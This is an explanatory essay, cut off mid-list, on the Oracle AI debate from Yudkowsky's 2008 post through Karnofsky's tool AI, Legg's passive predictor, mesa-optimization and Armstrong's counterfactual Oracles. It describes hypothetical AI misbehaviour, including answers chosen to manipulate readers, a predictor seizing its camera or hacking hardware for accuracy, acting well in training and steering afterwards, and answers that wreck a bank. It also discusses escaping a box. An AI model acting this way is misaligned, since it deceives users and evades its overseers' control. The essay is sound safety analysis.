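# Yudkowsky's "Dreams of Friendliness" and the proposal to build an AI that only answers questions

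## 2008: the Oracle proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

An Oracle, or Oracle AI, is an AI whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers to questions. It controls no robots or money, and people decide what to do with its answers. The idea often comes up in discussions of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) because it seems to avoid the harder problem of giving such a machine goals that people would still be happy with after it had pursued them with all its ability.

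Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had been working for years on the harder problem of building a benevolent AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he called such an AI "Friendly", and the capitalized term remained in use. In his usage, a Friendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals reliably match what humans value, and Friendliness refers to that match rather than to good manners.

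On 31 August 2008 Yudkowsky turned to the Oracle in *Dreams of Friendliness*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were then the main writers. The post continues *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, published the day before, which discussed a plan to train an AI on human smiles. The plan assumed that because happy people smile, an AI rewarded for smiles would make people happy. Yudkowsky called this reasoning qualitative because it considers only which things increase together, and he found three faults in it. A superintelligence will find ways to get smiles that don't involve happiness. The boundary people draw around "happiness" is not a natural one, so the AI may draw it elsewhere. And an AI that pursues one human value very hard may wreck the others. *Dreams of Friendliness* treats its objections to the Oracle as further faults of the same kind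 and numbers them from four.

### What the supporters proposed

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, credits the name to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom made a case for the idea in an email to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: Passive AI* (2005). He was answering Michael Wilson, who had described the Oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Wilson thought it much easier to build than anything Yudkowsky had proposed, though still tremendously dangerous to have around. Bostrom replied that "preferred" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion.

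Bostrom did see a potential advantage, because he suspected that a question-answering goal would be easier to write down than the rival plan's goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had described that plan, an AI that acts on what humanity would want if, roughly, people knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom's sketch told the machine to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and to print ten pages. If people could also specify safe rules against crude disasters, such as the machine converting the universe into computer hardware, they could ask it for cancer drugs. Before launching any AI that acts on its own, they could also ask how best to build more ambitious AI.

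This Oracle has a goal, but in the version Yudkowsky reports hearing most often, the AI would *only* answer questions, so it wouldn't need any goals and therefore wouldn't need to be Friendly. His post replies to both versions, and one reply is stronger than the other.

### The argument that an answerer needs goals

The reply to the no-goals version rests on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky had explained the idea that June in *Optimization and the Singularity*, an essay he later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He uses the example of a car. Randomly rearranging its atoms would almost certainly not produce anything that travels, so whatever produced the car can hit a very small target. Engineers do this by thinking, while natural selection produces cats and butterflies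 without thought. Yudkowsky adds that neither humans nor evolution have consistent preferences, so "optimization process" is an approximation in both cases. "Goal" has a similarly thin meaning in the argument below and doesn't require a wish or anything that feels like one.

The argument then runs:

1. A good answer to a hard question is rare among all the outputs a machine could produce.
2. To find one reliably, the machine has to search powerfully. That includes choosing what to learn, distilling what its sensors take in, and improving its own code.
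3. Such a search amounts to a goal (answer the question) with subgoals. A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal.
4. Strong optimization that does not share your values is dangerous.

If all four hold, an Oracle powerful enough to be worth asking is dangerous unless somebody has made it Friendly.

An invented example, not one of Yudkowsky's, puts some numbers on the first premise. Suppose an answer is a string of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text. There are $2^{1000}$ such strings. Be generous and let $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, count as good answers. A random pick then succeeds with probability

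$$\frac{2^{20}}{2^{1000}} = 2^{-980} \approx 10^{-295}.$$

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, converts this sort of figure into bits by taking the probability that a random pick would do at least as well as the actual result, inverting it, and taking the base-two logarithm. By this measure, a process that reliably lands among the good answers exerts at least 980 bits of optimization, compared with about 20 for one that reliably hits a one-in-a-million target.

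The first premise is hard to dispute, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the enormous number might lead you to expect. A program that multiplies two 500-bit numbers has one right output among $2^{1000}$ possibilities and produces it every time, yet nobody worries about its values. Yudkowsky more or less conceded the general point in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he wrote that he was measuring the size of the target and was not trying to describe any particular way of searching for it.

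So the argument depends mostly on the second premise. People worked out how to multiply and wrote the method into the program, but nobody has a method for answering "how do we cure this cancer?". The machine has to work out for itself what to look at and how to reason about it, and if it starts out less than superintelligent, it also has to work out how to rewrite itself into a superintelligence. This is the search Yudkowsky has in mind, and it is much more open-ended than multiplication.

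An example from Yudkowsky's earlier post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* helps explain the third premise. A man who wants chocolate pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and he takes the keys back out. He didn't need a separate desire to carry keys. The subgoal came from his goal and his beliefs about the world, and it went away when those beliefs changed. An Oracle's subgoals would arise the same way, but they would rarely go away, because better information and better code help with nearly any question. Yudkowsky allows that people can quibble about the word "goal" here, but he insists that the optimization pressure is there whatever one calls it. Later critics attacked this step, arguing that searching for an answer is different from steering the world.

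He argues for the fourth premise by analogy. Natural selection optimized humans only for replication, but the result was a species with drives of its own, which has altered much of the Earth's land area and may yet make DNA obsolete. Humans in turn have produced side effects that they regret, because they weren't smart enough to foresee everything their best technologies would do. This is decent evidence that strong optimization has side effects, but it gives little idea of what an *Oracle's* would be. The post gives only one brief example of those, a universe tiled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers that use few resources. This outcome could satisfy a goal of answering lots of questions efficiently, because that goal doesn't include the people who wanted the answers. Yudkowsky thinks the danger would remain even if a designer ruled that outcome out.

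He also raises the problem of self-improvement. An Oracle might rewrite its own code a billion times on the way to superintelligence, and after all those rewrites it must still only answer questions. Keeping a goal fixed through so many changes is one of the basic difficulties of Friendly AI, and anyone building an Oracle faces it too.

### Why the mistake is tempting

Yudkowsky's explanation for why so many people find it natural to think that an answerer needs no goals, despite all this machinery, is that they consult their own experience. When somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you wanted anything, in the way you might want a promotion or a cookie. But you implicitly wanted to answer, and you relied on a lot that stayed in the background. You looked at a highly optimized watch, which you had bought with money, by turning your head, a skill you developed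 by crawling around curiously as an infant. You also needed a whole functionally optimized brain.

People predict other minds by using their own as a model, without examining how it works. This works well between humans because they share the same background machinery. When people apply the method to an AI, question-answering looks like a part they could keep without the optimization that produced it. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of the same oversight. The rule "test ideas by experiment" does nothing without a human brain to apply it, and chimpanzees could not use it, yet people talk as if the rule itself drove science.

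This diagnosis explains why "but it only answers questions" sounds like a complete design when it leaves out almost everything the builder would have to build. It doesn't add support to the four premises, because someone could be led to the no-goals view by this illusion and still be right.

### Who weighs the consequences

Even if the Oracle works as intended and isn't trying to control anything, people will act on its answers. A full Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky describes it, would foresee the results of its own acts and avoid plans whose results people would reject. An Oracle that doesn't weigh the consequences of its answers leaves that to its users, who by assumption understand far less than it does. Yudkowsky compares these users to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented. One commenter on the post gave the example of someone who asks how to take over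 the world and gets an answer that works.

Bostrom had already addressed a form of this worry in 2005, after Wilson predicted that some fool would soon ask an Oracle how to build an AI to serve his personal ends. Bostrom agreed that the right to ask would have to be limited. But he argued that whoever controls the first very powerful AI holds great power whether or not it is an Oracle, and that an unwise asker would presumably otherwise have built an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. This seems like a good reply, because how much Yudkowsky's point counts against Oracles depends on what one compares them with. He compares them with a finished Friendly AI, which he calls the "impossible-seeming full case of the problem". An Oracle with foolish users looks considerably better than a careless attempt at an autonomous superintelligence.

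To fix this problem, designers could have the Oracle consider the consequences of its answers and warn people who stand to lose something they value. The Oracle would then have to care about the same things people do, so the designers would still have to solve Friendliness. Yudkowsky adds that if the Oracle could work out which questions people *should* ask, people would hardly need to ask them.

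In a related argument, Yudkowsky considers a user who asks the Oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. To answer correctly, the Oracle would have to contain a correct account of what "the right thing" is, so it would already contain a solution to Friendliness. Yudkowsky calls such an Oracle "FAI-complete" (FAI is short for Friendly AI), after the computer science term "AI-complete", which describes a problem that would take a full AI to solve.

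The argument applies only to Oracles that can handle that question, not to a machine that knows only about proteins. One could also object that the builders may not have to supply the solution, because a good enough Oracle would work out what people mean by "right" as it works out other facts about them. Bostrom's suggestion of asking an Oracle how to proceed with more ambitious AI depends on some hope of this kind. Yudkowsky answers that clever schemes for getting the AI to solve the problem tend to hide it in the second step. Here the second step would be checking that the Oracle had understood "right" as its builders meant it, and they would have to check this in code that they couldn't have written. He shows that the difficulty has moved to this step, but not that it is still as large.

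### No effects except through answers

Supporters often add at this point that the Oracle could be kept in a sealed box. Yudkowsky's general answer is that the people who talk to it are themselves a weak point. His imagined opponent then concedes that the AI needs a goal and proposes something close to Bostrom's version, in which the AI's goal is to affect the world only through its answers, and any other effect has infinite negative utility. The opponent argues that this must be simpler than extrapolating the volition of humanity.

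To see what goes wrong, one needs the standard picture of a goal-directed decision. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. Since the agent usually can't be certain what an action will lead to, it weights each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \mid a).$$

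*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utilities of the two actions are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives her the penicillin.

Now add the proposed rule. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ has some forbidden side effect, and $u(a)$ the ordinary, finite value of the action when it has none. Then

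$$EU(a) = (1 - p(a))\,u(a) + p(a)\cdot(-\infty) = -\infty \quad \text{whenever } p(a) > 0.$$

For a physical machine, $p(a)$ is never zero. Electrons move through its transistors, and if it has a hard drive, the spinning disk's gravity shifts objects outside the computer by distances on the order of a neutron's diameter. The opponent objects that such small effects don't count, but small disturbances can grow through ordinary chaotic physics, as with the butterfly and the hurricane. Printing a cure for cancer, printing gibberish and shutting down therefore all score minus infinity. Since every action ties, the AI can't follow the instruction to pick the best one. (The formalism in that earlier post allows only real numbers as utilities, and minus infinity isn't one.) Yudkowsky notes that a tiny unavoidable probability of a forbidden effect is enough to ruin the goal system in this way.

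An obvious repair, which Yudkowsky doesn't work through, is to replace the infinite penalty with a large finite one, $M$. The machine could then rank its options again, but if every action is certain to have *some* side effect, every action loses the same $M$, and the ranking is the same as with no penalty. To be useful, the penalty has to be larger for effects that matter more. An effect's initial physical size is a poor guide to how much it matters, because chaos can make small effects grow into large ones. So somebody has to tell the machine which effects matter, and this is a question about human values.

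Yudkowsky admits that infinite negative utility is a silly suggestion, though he had heard people make it. He is more interested in why it sounds sensible. People see a world of separate objects and noteworthy events, which he compares to an XML file, a text format in which every item has a label. In such a world, a machine's "effects" are like rays coming out of it, and one could tell it to switch them off. The physical world has no such rays. It also has no basic category of "questions from the programmers", let alone of questions as the programmers meant them. A superintelligence might also divide the world up in ways nobody had thought of. People once didn't know that they were made of cells, and a superintelligence could perhaps keep track of every cell in the solar system.

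Bostrom's sketch lists the means the AI may use, such as particular circuits and sources of information, rather than forbidding all effects. That makes it a better proposal than the one Yudkowsky rebuts, but someone still has to specify what "these circuits" means, and the machine will follow that specification even where it fails to capture what its writer meant. Bostrom had acknowledged this, since his case depended on being able to specify safe rules. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard that is. Yudkowsky makes a strong case that it isn't easy, but Bostrom claimed only that it seemed easier than specifying humanity's extrapolated volition, and nothing in the 2008 post refutes that.

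### What Yudkowsky leaves open

Yudkowsky does not rule out building an Oracle in the post ("I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle"). He argues that getting one to behave like its supporters' simple picture of it is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", and that no solution stated only in everyday terms would work.

In the comments, a reader asked whether making the first Friendly AI an Oracle would be a worthwhile safety measure, or whether it would add only a couple of bits of safety to the fifty that the theory already gave. Yudkowsky replied that Bostrom, one of the few people in the field he did not disagree with lightly, thought the concept might be important, so every year or so he reconsidered how much safety it would add. He said it should properly be called a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all the theory and proofs.

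Another reader, Peter, complained that the post hadn't tried to evaluate the best possible Oracle. He asked whether it would take questions in English or in something as precise as software, and whether its designers would restrict what people could ask. He could imagine a range of systems, starting with an ordinary tool for verifying programs. Yudkowsky discussed only the most advanced kind. He wrote that the best version was a Friendly Oracle AI whose builders had guaranteed its self-improvement and taught it what "should" means, and which checked the distant effects of its answers and could refuse to give them. He asked whether someone able to build that would still gain substantial safety by having it only answer questions. He didn't answer, and said only that this was the question he looked at once a year.

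A third commenter gave a reason the gain could be real. People could first ask a Friendly Oracle to review the plans for an unrestricted Friendly AI. The two designs might well share a bug, but a bug that would be catastrophic in an AI acting on its own might be survivable in one that only gives answers, and the Oracle could then point it out.

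## 2008 to 2022: does a powerful answerer need goals?

The disputed step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference from "finding a good answer takes a powerful search" to "the answerer has goals". LessWrong's wiki entry gives the strongest version of this step, that every Oracle will turn out to be like an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world. Readers first objected in the comments under the post, and better versions of the objection appeared over the next fourteen years. By 2021, Yudkowsky himself was defending a position rather different from the one he took in 2008.

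### Legg's passive predictor

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made the first serious attempt to describe a powerful answerer without goals. In the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, he described a system that uses incoming data to update one huge probability distribution. People get answers by looking up how likely one event is given another. Nothing in the system tries to obtain information or develops subgoals. Legg called it a very fancy version of GZIP, a common file compression program, on an absurdly large computer.

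The comparison relies on the standard result that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a predictor assigns probability $p$ to the next symbol, an encoder can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A letter with a predicted probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, while a blind guess among 26 letters takes 4.7. So a better GZIP is a better predictor, and improving it doesn't seem to give it goals.

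A commenter named Vladimir objected that accurate beliefs are a narrow target like any other, so the machine would have the usual reason to acquire more computing power. Legg answered that the machine only runs its algorithm on the data and halts. Vladimir then suggested that the danger might start when a system models the world well enough to treat its own hardware and everything outside it as parts of the same computation, because computing outside the box might then be more efficient. Legg found this plausible and wrote that it "would be really bad news" if the line between the two kinds of system was that thin.

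Yudkowsky asked what the passive machine could learn, and whether it could infer Newton's laws. Legg had in mind something like context tree weighting, a method that predicts each symbol by averaging over many simple models of how that symbol depends on the ones just before it. He guessed this method wouldn't find Newton's laws, though adding another standard learning method might let it approximate their effects. He still thought such a machine could be useful, for instance in predicting financial markets.

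Yudkowsky thought a real Oracle would have to search over arbitrary programs for ones that fit its data, and nobody would control what it found. The best predictor might succeed because it contained a self-improving AI, or because it used the machine's internet connection to take over other computers. He also wondered what would happen if someone asked what a typical unFriendly AI would do. The machine might have to run one internally to answer, and that AI might produce output that manipulated whoever read it. Another commenter objected that a program that only *proves* compression methods efficient would never release anything dangerous. This seems right, but people would presumably want to run the best method afterwards.

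Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues later named the worry about what a search might turn up. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), they use "mesa-optimization" to mean that a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. Training is then an outer search that may produce an inner search, whose objective may differ from the one the developers trained for.

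Legg conceded that running arbitrary code could be a problem, and that his own machine might fall short of what Yudkowsky would call an Oracle. But he had shown that answering questions doesn't in itself require goals, since a GZIP-like predictor has none and can answer quite a few. Yudkowsky had also argued in the post that an Oracle *needs* goals, but in his reply he claimed only that a strong enough search *might* find a program that has them. How likely this is depends on how the builders run the search.

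### Karnofsky's tool

The objection came up again in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute. He discussed the objection with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's warnings seriously. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky pointed out that once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it almost immediately, without rewriting any of their own code. With a good enough understanding of prediction, computers might surpass humans at that in the same way.

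Tallinn hadn't considered this scenario. After a day's thought, he replied that such a predictor would be unstable because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimize atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about people using it to gain power. He compared the predictor to Google Maps, which doesn't drive your car unless you connect the car to it.

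Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this one of his main objections to the Institute's work. He called such a system a tool AI, meaning one that calculates and displays options but has no overall aim and doesn't carry any of them out. The passage, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes tools and agents as two-step programs that both begin by calculating the action $A$ that would maximize some parameter $P$, given a data set $D$. An agent then executes $A$, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other options that score well.

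Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores routes by things like distance and traffic and shows the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings. Karnofsky allowed that one could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as to any other, but no such function drives the program, so it has no reason to trick anyone. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but this would be an ordinary error.

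Karnofsky quoted the central passage of the 2008 post and called it vague. That is fair on the question of goals, because Yudkowsky had said that the search must hit a very small target, but not whether that target was a set of answers or a state of the world. He also hadn't explained why ordinary software, which routinely hits small targets, doesn't need goals. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and accepted that the Institute had not written a clear answer to the tool argument.

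Karnofsky also addressed the subgoals in the 2008 argument. A tool takes its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it can print a recommendation to collect some. If people use it to improve its own code, they can stop the process after a set number of rounds and take the result as a new tool. These are sensible designs, but they assume that programmers can tell where the calculating ends and the acting begins. Programmers can tell this for Google Maps, but they may not know what goes on inside a program that was found by a search, which was Yudkowsky's worry in the exchange with Legg. They can still decline to connect such a program's output to anything.

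### What the Google Maps picture leaves out

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. He worked from a sketch of the program that Karnofsky had written for Tallinn. The program goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome from fixed data, scores the outcomes with a utility function built from the user's request, and reports the best action:

$$\text{report}\Big(\arg\max_{a}\; U\big(\text{predict}(a, D)\big)\Big).$$

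Yudkowsky counted four abilities that a question-answering AI needs and that nobody had explained. It has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to foresee consequences, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain its choice to a human.

He illustrated the third with the Rubik's Cube. Prediction is trivial there, because anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of moves leads. Yet by his account mathematicians took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its suggestions depend on those shortcuts as well as on the utility function. To beat humanity at such problems, it would have to study their structure and write new programs for them, as the mathematicians did. That goes beyond anything Google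 Maps does, and it is the 2008 premise about open-ended search again, now supported by a good example.

Explaining a plan is hard too. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, biologists may have no way to check. Designers might then reward the machine for giving people accurate beliefs about what will happen. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers, with 99.999% confidence, that he will die soon and nothing can be done. He believes it and ends his life. The prediction was accurate, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the machine may mislead people whenever a false belief leads to a better outcome.

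Whether this machine is *trying* to do something to the patient depends on a detail that a reader of Karnofsky's critique had noticed. The prediction function could score an option in either of two ways:

$$\sum_o U(o)\,P(o \mid \text{people carry out } a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_o U(o)\,P(o \mid \text{the machine prints } a).$$

If the machine uses the sum on the left, the text it prints describes a plan. The sum on the right treats printing the text as the action, so the machine will print whatever moves its reader in the desired direction. The disease example needs the sum on the right, but Karnofsky seems to have meant the one on the left, and a machine that uses that one gets no benefit from being believed. A small change in what the formula conditions on turns a planner into a manipulator, so Yudkowsky showed that a safe answerer is hard to specify, but not that it has goals.

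Yudkowsky comes closest to showing that a powerful answerer needs goals when he discusses the explaining step. A good explanation has to suit its reader, so a program that searches for one has to choose words for their expected effect on the reader's beliefs. This steers only one person's beliefs and, if all goes well, steers them towards the truth. Language models have since learned to explain plans largely by imitating human explanations, so nobody had to write this step out as a formula. But developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which does select words for their effect on a reader.

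A later commenter on the 2008 post thought the two men were talking past each other. Karnofsky builds an agent from a program that ranks options and an instruction to execute the best one, while Yudkowsky builds an answerer from a goal-seeking system whose goal is to answer. Engineers can likewise build any digital circuit from a single type of basic component, either NAND gates or NOR gates, but you can't infer from this which gates a particular circuit contains.

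Yudkowsky conceded a fair amount in 2012. He allowed that a planning Oracle that doesn't modify itself might turn out to be the best choice. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human one without self-improvement. What he denied was that the idea was obviously right, or that its builders could do without Friendly AI specialists. Some supporters of tools had no quarrel with this. Steve, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, grants that nobody knows how to build an Oracle safely and says he never claimed it was easy. (He added in 2022 that the post no longer reflected his thinking.)

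Karnofsky also changed his mind, but about the experts. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says he had once wondered why so few experts worried about giving AI the right values, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be their reason. After getting to know the field, he stopped believing that they had strong reasons of this kind, and he came to take the risk much more seriously. He doesn't say there that a tool must have goals.

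### Searching for an answer and steering the world

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguished two ideas that people in the dispute had kept mixing. A system can be an optimizer because it solves an optimization problem, like a program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule within fixed limits, or because it reliably pushes its surroundings towards some state, as people do.

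A system can search through options without steering the world, or the reverse. If you wire the scheduling program to a robot in some arbitrary way, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push the world in any particular direction. A simple learning agent can steer its surroundings by looking up which action has worked before, with no internal search. *Selection vs Control* suggests guided missiles as another likely example of steering without search, since they may follow a target using explicit formulas without comparing alternatives.

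Skalse criticized a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that goes from a tool AI's powerful internal search to the conclusion that the tool might start pursuing goals in the world. Skalse saw no argument connecting the two, and thought that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* also conflated them, or at least left it unclear which one Yudkowsky meant. This looks correct. Yudkowsky's premises about small targets and open-ended thinking establish that a powerful answerer would search, but his analogies with natural selection and human technology are about pursuing goals in the world. He still needs a reason why a strong search would lead an AI to do that.

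One of Skalse's readers pointed out that every program runs on a physical machine, so every search changes the world a little. Skalse replied that a program solving a set of equations still differs from one that optimizes the state of the computer it runs on, even though both heat the chip. A better suggestion concerned a program that searches for faster ways to do its own calculations. Suppose it predicts how quickly each candidate program would deliver the answer, and one candidate would use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router, hack a bank account and order more hardware. If this is the quickest way, the search selects it. The reader who suggested this also proposed a repair, which is to score candidates with a fixed formula for estimating speed, as computer scientists do on paper, so that speed gained by changing the world doesn't improve a candidate's score.

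Another reader argued that a pure searcher generally won't turn itself into a steerer, but that training can turn it into one. If developers keep adjusting a system for better performance, it may start as a searcher and later become a steerer. Skalse didn't object, since he hadn't claimed that this change never happens. He wanted people to notice when an argument relied on it.

### Plans for someone else to carry out

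By September 2021 Yudkowsky's argument no longer depended on the answerer having goals. In a long written dialogue that month, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested to him that systems trained mainly to predict might understand the world much better than people do while having much less drive to change it. Yudkowsky doubted that training would separate the two so neatly. He said nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also getting something very close to a driver of blue cars. He made a partial exception for formal mathematics, where he thought a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent might well be possible.

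Ngo then asked about a system that only writes down plans for humans to look at and doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write. He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs tiny machines as strings of DNA. He argued that it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends the strings straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them from the screen into an email. A plan is a path from the present to some outcome, so a powerful search for plans is a powerful search for ways to change the world, whoever carries them out. He compared a planner that doesn't steer toward outcomes to "nonwet water". *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* contains a shorter version of the argument, in which a speaker called John says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the AI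 that makes decisions.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", if anyone could build it. But ordinary training might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical cases, and a plan that would kill its operators in an imagined world might also kill them in the real one. Someone could also give it the real world as its next hypothetical. When the moderator, Nate Soares, raised the difference between describing a plan and executing it, Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ but said a single line of code would remove the difference. That line would be essentially the master program Tallinn had described ten years earlier.

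Some made-up numbers show what the difference could be worth. Suppose that 90% of the plans a machine finds for some hard task have a disastrous flaw. An agent that executes the first plan it finds causes a disaster 90% of the time. Now let people read each plan first, and suppose they catch nine out of ten flawed plans and approve all the sound ones. The share of approved plans that are flawed is then

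$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 47\%.$$

If the plans are so complicated that readers catch only one flaw in five, the figure rises to 88%, and reading them achieves almost nothing. So Karnofsky's display step is valuable as long as people can judge the plans, but Yudkowsky is talking about plans too complicated for that.

His new position is easier to defend than the one from 2008, but it covers less. It applies to Oracles that produce plans for hard real-world tasks, and has little bearing on one that estimates the boiling point of a new compound or the chance of rain.

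### What training rewards

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post from April 2022, tries to re-establish the original claim for machines that only predict. A "consequentialist" here is a system that pursues its objective by any route that works. Suppose developers score a model on how well it predicts the input from a camera. The highest possible score goes to a model that seizes the camera and feeds it a blank picture forever. Developers could try to prevent this by training the model only on old recordings, which it can't affect. But the post argues that a general predictor makes thousands of small decisions every second, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking, and that training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. If the predictor later became able to hack its own hardware, it would naturally use that ability for accuracy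 too. The post presents this only as a default assumption and acknowledges that none of it necessarily follows.

A commenter answered with the mathematics of training. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, $\ell$ for its prediction error, and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of data it faces, which may depend on its own predictions. The slope of the average error then has two parts:

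$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \ell] + \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\ell\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta].$$

The first part rewards better predictions of the data as it stands, and the second rewards changing the world so that the data becomes easier to predict. When the training data is a fixed record, $P$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the second part is zero. A model that gives up some accuracy now to make later predictions easier gets a worse score, and training moves it back toward accuracy.

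The writer replied that a clever enough model would behave perfectly during training and start steering only afterwards, so training wouldn't select against it. The commenter pointed out that one could equally imagine a model that predicts perfectly in training and then shows a picture of a paperclip forever. Anyone who expects the steering model has to explain why training would produce that one in particular, when a half-competent version would sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training and lose accuracy by steering too early. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, since the post's only explanation is the analogy with small decisions. But the calculation covers only training on a fixed record. If developers train a predictor on what happens after people have read its predictions, the second term is no longer zero.

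## 2012 to 2026: Armstrong's Oracle designs and the problem of self-fulfilling answers

While Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued over whether an Oracle needs goals, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how people might control one that has goals. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they conclude that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

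They accept much of the 2008 argument. A useful answer has to be informative as well as true. If somebody asks how to avoid a disease, "by not catching it" is true but useless, and so is a correct list of where every molecule in the body should be. To give a useful answer, the Oracle has to understand the concepts people think in. The three also hold that making an Oracle Friendly is "not much simpler" than making any other AI Friendly, which is close to Yudkowsky's remark that the proper name would be "Friendly Oracle AI".

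Unlike him, they conclude that Oracles deserve research even if nobody knows how to make one Friendly. Builders could aim for two narrower things, accurate answers and containment, and the three think both are simpler problems than making AI safe in general. The obvious gap in this position is that the answers leave the box by design and then change what people do. Armstrong's later designs address part of this problem.

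### Accurate answers that change the outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes true, or truer, because people act on it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets full reward for accuracy.

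The usual way to reward accuracy is a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true expectation earns the best expected score. For a number $F$ and an answer $o$, a common one is $-(F-o)^2$. If the answer has no influence on $F$, the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2\big] = -\text{Var}(F) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F]-o\big)^2.$$

The first part is the variance of $F$, which the Oracle can't change if no one reads its answer. The second is zero when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$, so the Oracle scores best by answering honestly. But once people read the answer, both the variance and the expected value of $F$ may depend on $o$. The Oracle can then improve its score by choosing an answer that makes $F$ easier to predict, even if the answer is slightly false.

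Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three answers, 10%, 60% and 90%, would come true if the newspaper published them. The example shows only that there can be several such answers, but their scores can also be calculated. Let $F$ be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The expected penalty is then 0.09 for answering either 10% or 90%, even though the bank will probably survive in the first case and fail in the second. The smallest penalty, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to 94.6%. An Oracle that minimized this penalty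 would therefore probably wreck the bank, and it would also overstate the probability of a run.

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one answer would come true if published, but another answer scores better. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close as one likes to one that would come true, provided the prediction's influence is limited. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

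### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong's solution is to score the Oracle only when its answer has had no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual Oracle. It works as follows:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months.
2. The Oracle produces an answer $o$, and a random draw decides whether an erasure happens. Erasures are rare.
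3. If there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
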